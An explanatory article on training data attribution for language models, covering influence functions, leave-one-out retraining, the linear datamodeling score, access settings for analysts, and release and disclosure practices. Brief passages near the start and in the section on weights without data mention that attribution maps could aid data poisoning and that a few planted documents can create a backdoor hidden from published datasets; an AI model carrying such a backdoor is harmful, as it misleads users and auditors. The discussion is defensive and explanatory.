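# Training data attribution when only the final model is available

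## What training data attribution asks

Training data attribution is a set of methods for tracing a machine learning model's behaviour back to individual examples in its training data. The model is a fixed program plus a long list of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. The analyst picks one output of the finished model, such as the probability it gives to a certain answer, and scores every training example by how much it matters to that output. Analysts differ in how much of the training process they can see, but they use the same terms and ask the same basic question.

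Most of the interest is practical, and the most obvious use is debugging. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital. They had removed all but four children from the training data, and three of those four had returned. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. When Koh and Liang scored each training patient's influence on one of these errors, the four children scored 30 to 40 times as high as the next patient. Scores also help find mislabelled data, since a wrongly labelled example tends to have an unusually large effect. Developers use them to choose or filter training data, although *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of such applications, found that simple baselines without attribution are sometimes good enough. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*,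 Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) mention bias and safety audits, and add that a map from data to abilities would also help someone who wanted to poison the data. Another use is data valuation, which means working out what each contributor's data is worth, but *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) warns that scores alone establish neither copying nor a right to compensation.

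### One training run

Koh and Liang's mislabelling experiment trained a small spam filter on 4,147 emails and tested it on 1,035. The training set is $D = \{z_1, \dots, z_n\}$, where each $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$ pairs a record $x_i$ of the words in an email with a label $y_i$, which is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. The model is a logistic regression with one parameter, or weight, per word, and these weights form the vector $\theta$. To classify an email, it adds up the weights of the words present, $\theta^\top x$, and converts the total into a probability of spam with the function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$.

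Training typically starts from parameters $\theta^{(0)}$, which are often small random numbers. At each step, the computer takes a batch of emails and calculates the loss $L(z_i; \theta)$ for each email $z_i$. The loss is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The computer then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many updates the developer stops training, and the parameters at that point are the final parameters $\theta^f$. The developer may also save copies of the parameters during training, called checkpoints.

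Saving the full state of a training run often means saving more than the parameters. Adam, an optimizer (update rule) common in language model training, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats the parameters and these averages together as the state of the run, because the next update depends on all of them. Someone who has only $\theta^f$ lacks the averages.

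Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) write all of this as $\theta^f = A(D, \theta^{(0)})$ in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. The training algorithm $A$ covers the optimizer, the learning rate (the size of each parameter update), the number of steps, the order of the data and the random seeds. They write the measured output, which is the number the analyst wants to explain, as $g(z, \theta)$, where $z$ is a test example. Very often $g$ is the model's loss on $z$. The attribution score of training example $z_i$ is $a_i$.

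### Leaving one example out

Suppose the spam filter lets an advertisement through. Did some training email help bring that about? The usual way to make the question precise is counterfactual: what would the loss on the advertisement have been if email $i$ had never been in the training set? For a spam filter one can just find out. Delete the email to get the smaller dataset $D_{-i}$, train again from scratch, and compare:

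$$a_i = g\big(z, A(D_{-i}, \theta^{(0)})\big) - g\big(z, A(D, \theta^{(0)})\big).$$

If the loss on the advertisement is 0.70 with the email and 0.74 without it, the score is $+0.04$, and the email was helping. A negative score means the filter would have done better without it. (Some authors subtract the other way round, so it pays to check the sign before comparing papers.)

This is leave-one-out retraining. The spam filter needs 4,147 extra training runs, which is manageable for such a small model, but the method is infeasible for a language model. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) worked with a model of 8 billion parameters and a training set of 365 million passages. Even one training run at that scale takes a lot of computation.

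Besides taking a lot of compute, leave-one-out can miss the combined effect of several examples. If the training set holds two copies of the same misleading email, deleting either one changes almost nothing because the other is still there. Both get scores near zero, though deleting the pair might fix the filter. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem among the reasons researchers increasingly question leave-one-out as a target.

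Deletion is also only one of the changes an analyst could consider. Matlin and colleagues discuss two others, giving an example slightly more weight and swapping one mixture of data for another, and point out that an estimate made for one of these changes does not carry over to the rest. An analyst therefore can't answer "How much did this example matter?" without first specifying the change.

### Slopes and curvature

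Most methods avoid retraining by estimating its effect with calculus, which requires the gradient and the Hessian of the loss. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss rises if that parameter increases slightly while the others stay fixed. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient. The Hessian describes how the slopes change as the parameters move, and so how sharply the loss surface curves. Near a minimum, a small step raises the loss more in directions where the surface curves more sharply.

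For the spam filter both have short formulas. The loss on one email is $L(z_i;\theta) = \log(1 + e^{-y_i \theta^\top x_i})$ and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta) = -\,\sigma(-y_i\theta^\top x_i)\, y_i x_i .$$

Adding the losses of all training emails gives the empirical risk $R(D;\theta) = \sum_i L(z_i;\theta)$, the quantity that training tries to make small. Its Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, with $\partial^2 R / \partial\theta_j \partial\theta_k$ in row $j$ and column $k$:

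$$H(\theta) = \nabla_\theta^2 R(D;\theta) = \sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)\, x_i x_i^\top ,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of spam that the model gives to email $i$.

Suppose the trained filter gives the word "prize" a weight of 3, and an email contains only that word. With the correct label, spam, the slope of its loss with respect to the weight is $-\sigma(-3)$, about $-0.05$. The model already fits this email well, so the email has little effect on the weight. If the email is mislabelled as not spam, the slope becomes $\sigma(3)$, about $0.95$, which is twenty times as large and has the opposite sign. This is why mislabelled examples stand out. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in their spam data and then checked emails in order of estimated influence. They repaired the dataset after fewer checks than when they went in order of training loss or at random.

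The Hessian accounts for the effect of the other training examples. Each one-word "prize" email adds about $0.045$ to the curvature along that weight, so 200 of them add about 9 and two add only $0.09$. Removing one email therefore moves the weight much less when there are 200 than when there are two. Influence functions, the best-known family of estimates, combine the gradient of the training example, the gradient of the measured output and the inverse of the Hessian. A model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, which is too many to store, let alone invert, so every method for large models relies on some approximation. The theory behind these estimates is also cleanest at a minimum of the loss, and neural networks usually stop training before they reach one.

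### Same data, different model

With a small penalty on large weights, the spam filter's loss has exactly one minimum, and any competent training run ends close to it. But a neural network's loss has many local minima. Two runs on identical data end with different parameters because the starting parameters and the order of batches are random, and the two models will disagree on some test examples.

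The disagreement can be large. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained models on many random subsets of a dataset, several times per subset, and split the variance in outputs into a part due to the choice of subset and a part due to the random choices in a run, $\xi$. For a small image classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the variance due to $\xi$ was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of subset. For the language models they tested, the ratio was 0.19 (BERT on a question-answering task) and 0.39 (GPT-2 on Wikipedia text). Removing one photograph presumably has a much smaller effect than changing the whole subset, so a single leave-one-out comparison with fresh seeds on CIFAR-10 would mostly measure the effect of $\xi$.

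One remedy is to repeat each run with different seeds and average the outputs, which replaces the measured output with its expected value over $\xi$. The score then describes what the training algorithm tends to produce, and any particular model may differ. Ilyas and Engstrom prefer to fix the seeds and the data order, which requires control over training, so that only the data can vary and the score describes one specific model.

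### Checking the scores

How would anyone know whether a set of scores is right? Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the test that has since become standard, the linear datamodeling score or LDS. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training set, each containing the same fraction of it. Train a model on each subset and record the measured output on test example $z$, averaged over a few seeds; call this $\bar g(z, S_j)$. Then predict the same outputs from the attribution scores alone, by adding up the scores of the examples each subset leaves out. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two lists:

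$$\mathrm{LDS}(z) = \rho\Big(\big\{\bar g(z,S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^m,\ \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i:\, z_i \notin S_j} a_i\Big\}_{j=1}^m\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the entries. Researchers average the result over many test examples. (Park and colleagues use the opposite sign for scores and add up the examples that stay in, which gives the same ranking.)

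A score of 1 means the predictions rank the subsets by output in exactly the right order. A score of 0 means they do no better on average than a random order. Real methods cover nearly the whole range. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and checked four methods against 400 repeat runs. The method that differentiates through the entire training run scored 0.98, and three approximations that need less compute scored 0.39, 0.26 and 0.18.

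The test requires training many models. Park and colleagues suggest 100 to 500, and the protocol in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) multiplies the number of subsets by the number of seeds. With too few seeds, chance variation in the retrained outputs pulls the correlation towards zero, however good the method is. Vary and colleagues give the size of this effect for the ordinary (Pearson) version of the correlation. With $R$ seeds per subset and a chance-to-data variance ratio $\lambda$, the measured value is the true one divided by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$. At their CIFAR-10 ratio, a perfect method would score about 0.77 with five seeds and about 0.48 with one. A middling LDS on image data may therefore reflect the number of seeds as much as the quality of the method.

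Even a clean LDS depends only on rank order, so a method can overstate every effect tenfold without lowering its score. LDS also assumes that individual effects add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports a case with twelve groups of training data in which a model of their joint effects had a rank correlation of 0.164 with the true outcomes, compared with 0.031 for the summed individual scores.

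### Influence and resemblance

Training data attribution here means finding the training data that influenced a model to produce an output. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls this contributive attribution and distinguishes it from corroborative attribution, which is finding a source that supports the output. Many people who hear "attribution" will expect the corroborative kind, something like a citation of the training passage that the output came from. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) separates out a third question, whether the developer used a given piece of data at all.

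Text matching is far easier to do at scale. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, which takes about four and a half seconds to search 4.6 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of training text for verbatim matches with a model's answer. They state that users should not read the matches as causes of the answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) has a similar disclaimer for a system that retrieves the training examples a model represents most similarly to its output.

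Chang and colleagues compared BM25, a classic search formula based on shared words, with their own gradient-based method, TrackStar, on thousands of factual questions. BM25 was better at finding sentences that state the fact, scoring 0.59 to TrackStar's 0.37 on a scale where 1 means such a sentence always comes first. For example, for the prompt about which country the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from, TrackStar's top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. They then gave the finished model a single extra training step on each retrieved sentence. TrackStar's sentences raised the probability of the right answer by 0.90 percentage points on average, compared with 0.41 for BM25's and 0.52 for sentences already known to state the fact. This test measures a sentence's effect on the finished model, which may differ from its effect during training, but the results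 are evidence against the idea that the best match has the most influence.

Such a passage could be a real influence or an error of the method. Sindlinger and colleagues investigated this by controlling where an ability came from. They trained language models with and without the sentences that contain a given grammatical construction, such as reflexives like "himself", and checked whether removing those sentences removed the ability. Then they looked at which sentences three influence methods ranked highest for the model trained on all the sentences. The top sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the construction. How often they did varied with the construction, the size of the model and the method.

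## Three levels of access to the training process

Sindlinger and colleagues could compare models with and without a grammatical construction in their training data because they trained the models themselves. People who download a finished model usually can't make that kind of comparison. This would hardly matter for the spam filter, because its loss has a single minimum. Anyone who has the emails and the loss function can delete an email, minimise the loss again and get the same filter the developer would have got. Wei and colleagues point out that, for losses of this kind, it makes no difference whether the minimisation starts from scratch or from the finished filter. Training a neural network can lead to many different sets of parameters, so someone who wants to know how an example affected the training needs information about that training.

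Wei and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much access the analyst has to the training process. In the training-algorithm-available setting, the analyst can run the training algorithm $A$ on any subset of the data, which makes leave-one-out retraining possible. The attribution scores describe how the algorithm's result changes when the data changes.

In the checkpoints-available setting, the analyst cannot run $A$ but has material saved while it ran. This may be the parameters at intermediate steps, $\theta^{(t)}$, or the gradients at those steps, along with details of the algorithm such as the learning rates. Recording gradients has to be planned before training and slows it down. Quirke and colleagues estimate that their tool adds 17% to the running time. The analyst uses the saved material to follow an example's effect through training, and the scores describe the trajectory,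 the path that the parameters took to $\theta^f$.

In the final-model-only setting, the analyst has the final model, including its parameters $\theta^f$, but nothing from the process that produced it. The attribution scores describe that model, which is the one people will use.

The final-model-only setting is defined by what the analyst can do, so an analyst who has every file can still be in it. Wei and colleagues include cases where the training algorithm is "available but too computationally expensive or otherwise undesirable to re-run".

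All three settings assume that the analyst has the complete training dataset $D$, even the one named "final model only". Many developers publish a model's parameters but not its training data. Someone studying such a model can compute the gradient of the measured output but has no training examples to score, so they have less access than the final-model-only setting requires. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies access by whether the analyst knows the architecture or can query the model, but it also assumes the full dataset.

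### What each extra item adds

In the slides for their talk, Wei and colleagues draw the starting parameters, the intermediate parameters and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) as separate items, and an analyst may well have some of them without the others. A single training update shows what each is good for. In plain gradient descent, step $t$ changes the parameters to

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\sum_{z_i \in B_t} \nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta^{(t)}),$$

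where $B_t$ is the batch of examples at that step and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. If example $z_i$ appears only in this batch, its immediate effect on the parameters is $-\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta^{(t)})$. To calculate that, the analyst has to know which step used the example, the batch size and learning rate at that step, and the parameters at that step.

An analyst with only the final model can calculate the gradient only at $\theta^f$, and the gradient may have changed a lot during training. For the email that contains only the word "prize", the slope of the loss was about $-0.05$ at the finished filter's weight of 3. If the weight started at 0, the slope at the start was $-\sigma(0) = -0.5$, ten times as large. The email looks unimportant from the final slope alone, although emails like it are the reason the weight is 3. With checkpoints, the analyst can also calculate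 the slope at earlier points in training.

Learning rates and data order can matter just as much. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe training a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. They published the data, the code, the seed and a checkpoint every 100 steps. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak by the end of the run, and the batch size doubled for the last tenth of training. By the formula above, a document in the final steps moved the parameters about a twentieth as far as a document with the same gradient early in the main phase. The true ratio will differ because the run used a version of Adam, which rescales every update. Later training also had more time to undo the effect of the early document. An analyst who knows neither the learning rates nor the order has to treat the two documents alike.

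How much of this detail an analyst needs depends on the method. The exact calculation, set out in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), uses the learning rate at every step and a record of which batches contained the example. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* requires less detail because it splits the run into segments and estimates the average effect of an example within a segment. The analyst needs the learning rates, the number of steps and a few checkpoints (six in the paper's experiments), but not the example's exact position.

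Even this coarse information helps when training has stages. Suppose a developer trains a model first on web pages and then on textbooks. An influence function computed at $\theta^f$ pools the two datasets and assumes the final parameters are optimal for both, although the model may have forgotten some of the web pages.

Learning rates are also useful to someone who has no checkpoints. Influence functions for neural networks usually add a constant, called the damping term, to the Hessian before inverting it. Analysts tend to choose this constant by trial and error, but the paper on approximate unrolling derives it from the training run, as $1/(\bar\eta K)$ for a segment of $K$ steps with average learning rate $\bar\eta$. For 100 steps at a rate of 0.1, the damping term would be 0.1.

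With the starting parameters $\theta^{(0)}$, the analyst can subtract them from $\theta^f$ to get the total change that training made, then check whether an example pushes the parameters in that direction. The analyst also needs $\theta^{(0)}$ to rerun training from the same starting point.

An analyst who has a checkpoint without the optimizer state (for Adam, its running averages) can measure how the model behaved at step $t$ but cannot reproduce the next step. The averages take up a lot of space. Donaghy and colleagues use two bytes for each parameter and eight bytes for its two averages together, so the full state of their fairly small model takes about 16 gigabytes. Saving it at all 80,957 steps would have taken about 1.3 million gigabytes. The optimizer state is useful even without a trajectory, since Quirke and colleagues' library can use Adam's average of squared gradients to rescale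 the gradients it compares.

### What a seed does and does not fix

A random seed determines the starting parameters, the data order and any noise that training adds, so the same code, data and seed ought to give the same model. In practice they often don't, and Donaghy and colleagues explain why. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, $(1000 + 4) + 4$ comes to 1,000, while $1000 + (4 + 4)$ comes to 1,010. Different chips add long sums in different orders. They also turn the same seed into different random numbers, and ordinary data-loading software changes the order of the batches when the number of GPUs changes. Donaghy and colleagues wrote software that removes all these differences, so anyone can replay a step of their run on an ordinary computer and get the same parameters down to the last bit. Training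 with it was about five times slower than with standard software.

Exact reruns are worth some trouble because they change what the analyst can find out. Let $g$ be the measured output after training on altered data, and let $\hat g$ be a method's prediction of it. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected error over the random choices in training into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat g - g)^2\big] = \big(\hat g - \mathbb{E}[g]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(g).$$

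A better method can shrink the squared difference between $\hat g$ and the average output, but no attribution method can reduce the variance, which comes from chance. The variance falls to zero only when every random choice is fixed, so questions about one specific model require that control. Averaging perfect scores for many specific models would give perfect scores for the algorithm, but one could not recover the scores for any one model from that average. The training-algorithm-available setting therefore covers two different situations, depending on whether the analyst can reproduce the original run.

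### Borderline cases

Wei and colleagues exclude cases where retraining is too expensive from the training-algorithm-available setting. A developer who cannot afford to retrain a large model is therefore outside that setting, even if they wrote the algorithm. If they still have saved checkpoints, they are in the checkpoints-available setting. Otherwise, they are in the same position as an outsider who has the data and the final model.

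What counts as "too expensive" depends on the method, though. Leave-one-out retraining takes one run per training example. Differentiating through a whole training run scores every example at once, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that this takes close to the same amount of compute as training. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it took three to five times as much compute as training for each output they wanted to explain. A developer with enough compute for five more runs, but not five thousand, can explain one or two outputs this way, and for those it seems fair to say that the training algorithm is available.

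The same reasoning applies to outsiders. OPEN-1B comes with everything an analyst could need, but training it took 48 data-centre GPUs almost 28 days. Replaying the full run on one machine is infeasible, so for most people OPEN-1B is effectively a checkpoints-available release.

Late documents are an exception. No document appears twice in that run, so leaving out one that came up at step 80,000 would alter only the last 957 steps. An analyst could start from the saved state just before that step and redo the rest in about half a day on the original hardware. The result would be the same as retraining from scratch, since the earlier steps would not change. The analyst would have to set the document's loss to zero, as Quirke and colleagues' library does, because deleting the document would change the contents of later batches.

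A developer may publish the code and the data but not the seeds. If $A$ includes the seeds and the data order, the analyst does not strictly have $A$. They can still study the algorithm by running the code with their own seeds and averaging the results. However, they cannot recreate the published model, so for questions about that model they are in the final-model-only setting.

Published code is less useful without the training data. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) accompanies a language model that its developers grew in stages to 120 billion parameters. The weights and the code for the whole process are public, but users have to supply their own data, and the developers treat their logs and checkpoints as internal evidence. Running the code on other text would produce a related model, but it would not place the analyst in any of the three settings for the original.

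Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026), in *SwaFlow*, released much more. They trained a family of language models that learn to recover text from noise, and published 386 checkpoints with optimizer state, along with code that regenerates the data order from a seed. An analyst can look up which documents went into any checkpoint and resume training from it. This is the checkpoints-available setting with nearly all the extras. The training code and the settings of each run are also public, so someone who could pay for the computation (the developers used up to 256 GPUs) would have the training algorithm too.

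Many people download an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen and fine-tune it on their own data. They have the data and the algorithm for this stage, and they can save as many checkpoints as they like. Wei and colleagues allow $\theta^{(0)}$ to come from a pre-trained model, so for the fine-tuning examples this is the training-algorithm-available setting. For pretraining, these users have only the resulting model, and usually not the data. Quirke and colleagues likewise advise users that, with such models, methods that need checkpoints work only for the user's own fine-tuning run.

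In one demonstration, they fine-tuned a model of 7 billion parameters on 130 million tokens and scored each token for its effect on answers about biosecurity. They treated what the model had learned in pretraining as part of the starting point and did not score it. It is therefore better to assign a setting to each stage of training and its data than to the model as a whole. The boundary between settings can even fall within a single run. Ilyas and Engstrom's method requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and one way they achieve this is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting parameters. The scores then leave out the data from those first steps.

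Some developers publish a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, with no checkpoints from the fine-tuning. If the analyst has the fine-tuning data, this is the final-model-only setting plus the starting parameters. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, study such pairs. An example's gradient may point in one direction at the start of fine-tuning and in another later on, so they would like to have checkpoints from in between. They make up for the lack with "synthetic checkpoints", which are points on the straight line between the two models:

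$$\hat\theta_j = \Big(1 - \frac{j}{P}\Big)\theta^{(0)} + \frac{j}{P}\,\theta^f,$$

where $P$ is the number of checkpoints wanted. The real parameters need not have followed a straight line, so these are guesses and do not amount to the checkpoints-available setting. Morris and colleagues don't have the fine-tuning data either. They search public text for a substitute, so their own problem falls outside all three settings.

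More access never rules out a method, so a developer with full control of training can still use one that needs only the final model. Some methods can also be used with less access, in a reduced form. Park and colleagues' TRAK, for example, normally combines estimates from several trained models, but Wei and colleagues had to run it with just one. Each row of the table lists the methods that its setting adds to those in the rows below.

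| Setting | What the analyst has besides the training data and the final model | What the scores describe | Methods this setting adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm available | The training algorithm and the means to rerun it | The algorithm on average, or one specific model if the analyst can fix every random choice | Retraining on subsets of the data; differentiating through the whole run |
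| Checkpoints available | Intermediate parameters or gradients, and details such as learning rates | The training trajectory | Tracing an example's effect across checkpoints; approximating the run in segments |
| Final model only | Nothing that they can use | The final model | Further training with and without an example; comparing gradients at the final parameters; influence functions |

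## Why outside analysts usually have only the final model

The developer mostly determines which setting an outsider works in. Wei and colleagues expect whoever trained the model to keep the training algorithm and checkpoints, so everyone else has to work from the final parameters. Release practices in 2025 and 2026 largely match this expectation, but a large complication is that most developers who publish a model's weights also withhold the training data.

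### What developers publish

Donaghy and colleagues sort models into tiers by what users can get. Users of closed models, such as GPT Sol, Claude Opus, Gemini and Grok, send text through a website or an API (an interface for other programs) and receive text back, without learning the architecture or anything about the training run. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek or GLM, and run or fine-tune it on their own hardware, but the developers describe only some of their data and techniques. Open-source models, such as OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia, also come with the training data and the recipe.

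*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) names Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as examples of the most open models, because their developers also publish training code and checkpoints. The table combines the two accounts and adds SwaFlow, the family of text models with 386 public checkpoints. A dash marks an item that neither account covers.

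| Models | Weights | Data | Training code | Checkpoints | Data order | Optimizer state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini, Grok | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Qwen3, Kimi, DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 | Yes | Partly described | Partly described | Final one only | No | No |
| Apertus, Marin 32B | Yes | Yes | Recipe | — | — | — |
| OLMo, Pythia, SmolLM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | — |
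| SwaFlow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OPEN-1B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An analyst needs the data order to tell which documents the model was trained on. OPEN-1B's published dataset holds about 450 billion tokens from four public collections, but training stopped after 400 billion, so roughly one document in nine was never used. Without the order, an analyst would score those documents along with the rest and could easily give some of them high scores.

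Even complete data can be hard to use. Donaghy and colleagues did not remove near-duplicates across their two web collections, so some pages are probably in the data twice. Leave-one-out scores would understate the importance of those pages.

### Reasons for holding back

Storage is the easiest reason to check. Each of OPEN-1B's roughly 810 checkpoints takes about 16 gigabytes with its full state, for a total of 13,000 gigabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive. A model with a trillion parameters, saved at the same precision, needs 2,000 gigabytes for the parameters and another 8,000 for the optimizer state. Saving 810 checkpoints would take about 8 million gigabytes, more than anyone would upload.

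But some methods need only a handful of checkpoints. Six copies of the trillion-parameter model, without optimizer state, would take 12,000 gigabytes. That is slightly less than OPEN-1B's checkpoints take, though that model is some 600 times smaller. Storage therefore hardly explains why developers publish no checkpoints at all, although it does explain why they don't publish every one.

Trade secrets are probably a bigger reason. Michaelov and colleagues observe that developers of competing products report better and better performance while revealing less and less about how they achieved it. Publishing a dataset and its order would reveal the choice of data, the filtering and the proportions of the mix, and a competitor could learn a good deal from these.

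Developers also worry about lawsuits, because publishing a training set shows copyright holders and privacy regulators what is in it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers may rationally decide not to comply with AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Ignoring the law can cost up to $2,500 per violation, while an honest summary can help someone bring a copyright or privacy case, which may cost far more.

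An open model can also be weaker, though not necessarily because it is open. OPEN-1B averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size. Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as many tokens, partly because their exactly repeatable software is slow. Developers can publish data and checkpoints without such software, as OLMo's do.

### Weights without data

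Wei and colleagues say that models like those on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, have made the final-model-only setting ubiquitous. But their definition of the setting includes access to the training data, which people who download Qwen3 or DeepSeek-V4 don't get, so taken literally it covers far fewer models than their example suggests. People who download these models can calculate how training on any text would change the model, but this is training data attribution only if the text was in the training data, and they usually can't tell whether it was.

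Fully open models qualify, and usually offer more than the definition requires. OLMo and Pythia come with checkpoints, so an analyst who uses only the final parameters does so by choice. That choice can be reasonable, for example when someone developing a method for less open models wants to find out how much worse it performs without the checkpoints.

The most common real case is probably an open-weight model fine-tuned on a public dataset. Attribution scores will rank the fine-tuning examples even if the model already showed the behaviour before fine-tuning, so the original model is worth testing first.

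A developer can also show the data to an auditor in private. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, and to obtain access to the models for evaluation, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. An auditor who got both the dataset and the weights would be in the final-model-only setting. But other people might never see the results. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

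In all of these cases the analyst has to trust that the dataset is complete. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few documents are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. A developer could leave those documents out of the published data, and any attribution method would then rank only the remaining documents and miss the real cause. Shen and colleagues consider it very difficult to verify that a developer has disclosed everything, unless the analyst already knows what to test for.

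OPEN-1B's developers addressed this by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint of the training state, for every step. A volunteer can replay one step on the published data and check that the fingerprint matches. If volunteers together verify all 80,957 steps, they show that no other data was used. But the check relies on a proprietary software library owned by Gensyn, the company that trained the model.

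### What the law makes developers disclose

Disclosure laws don't necessarily give analysts the missing data. The EU's AI Act requires only that providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source models, publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form providers must fill in.

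The form covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, but the level of detail depends on where the data came from:

- **Public datasets.** Providers name and link to each large one, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images. They describe the others in general terms.
- **Scraped web pages.** Providers list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
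- **Licensed data.** Providers state whether they have any from rights holders, and whether it is text, images or something else.
- **Total size.** Providers tick one of three ranges. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

The European Commission does not require providers to disclose individual works or the exact mix of sources, partly in order to protect trade secrets.

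OPEN-1B is about the best case for an analyst who has only such a summary. Each of its four collections makes up at least 8% of the data, so a summary would name all four. The analyst could download them, but would then have to work out which parts the developers had used. From one collection of web pages, Donaghy and colleagues kept only about a quarter, the pages with the highest scores for educational value, and a summary needs to give only the "general approach" to such a selection. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues more broadly that such laws leave the practices and standards behind a dataset hidden.

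A summary of the training data is much less useful when the developer collected the web pages itself. If the summary names a newspaper's website, the analyst still doesn't know which articles the developer collected or which ones passed its filters. The analyst could gather articles from the site and score them as candidates, but some may never have been in the training data, and the most influential document may be on a site too small for the summary to list.

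Few public summaries of training content were available at first. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for them in January 2026 and found four, for SmolLM3, Apertus, Bielik and Bria 3.2, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded the five documents on up to 242 points. Apertus did best, scoring 93% for transparency, and Phi-4 did worst, scoring 33%.

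An analyst can learn little from a good grade about whether attribution is possible. Bria AI trained its model only on licensed data, so the form required it to disclose little, and its summary got 87% for transparency and 95% for usefulness. A provider in that position does not have to name any works. The Apertus summary is more useful to an analyst, but Apertus's developers publish the data anyway.

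The January search took place before anyone could enforce the rules. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. More summaries will presumably follow, but they won't contain what attribution needs unless the form changes.

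California's AB 2013 has no standard form for training data summaries. A summary may tell an illustrator which dataset to look at and when the developer collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). On 18 November 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal appeals court to stop California from enforcing the law against it, and the court had published no decision ten days later.

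A newer California bill, AB 412, would make developers list the registered copyrighted works they trained on. Joe Mullin argued on Techdirt in June 2026 that compliance is practically impossible because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list to check against. He may well be right, but his objection concerns ownership records. Attribution needs the training documents, regardless of who owns them, and the developer must have had those to train the model.

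Shen and colleagues rank possible disclosures by how much they reveal. From least to most revealing, these are descriptions of a dataset, membership access (which lets someone check whether a given document is in the dataset), samples, and the full data. The EU and California summaries are descriptions, but the final-model-only setting requires the full data.

Even membership access alone would help an analyst who has the weights, who could then confirm that a suspected document was in the training data before scoring it. Shen and colleagues find that no current policy requires such access. The European Commission only recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular website.

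### Which research questions need more than weights

For research in general, Michaelov and colleagues argue that the choice between a closed and an open model limits what a study can conclude. They see three problems with closed models. First, the model behind a product name changes. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Second, a chat product may combine a language model with hidden instructions, web search and filters, so a researcher cannot tell which part produced an answer. Third, researchers get only text back, but many tests need the probability of a sentence the researcher has chosen.

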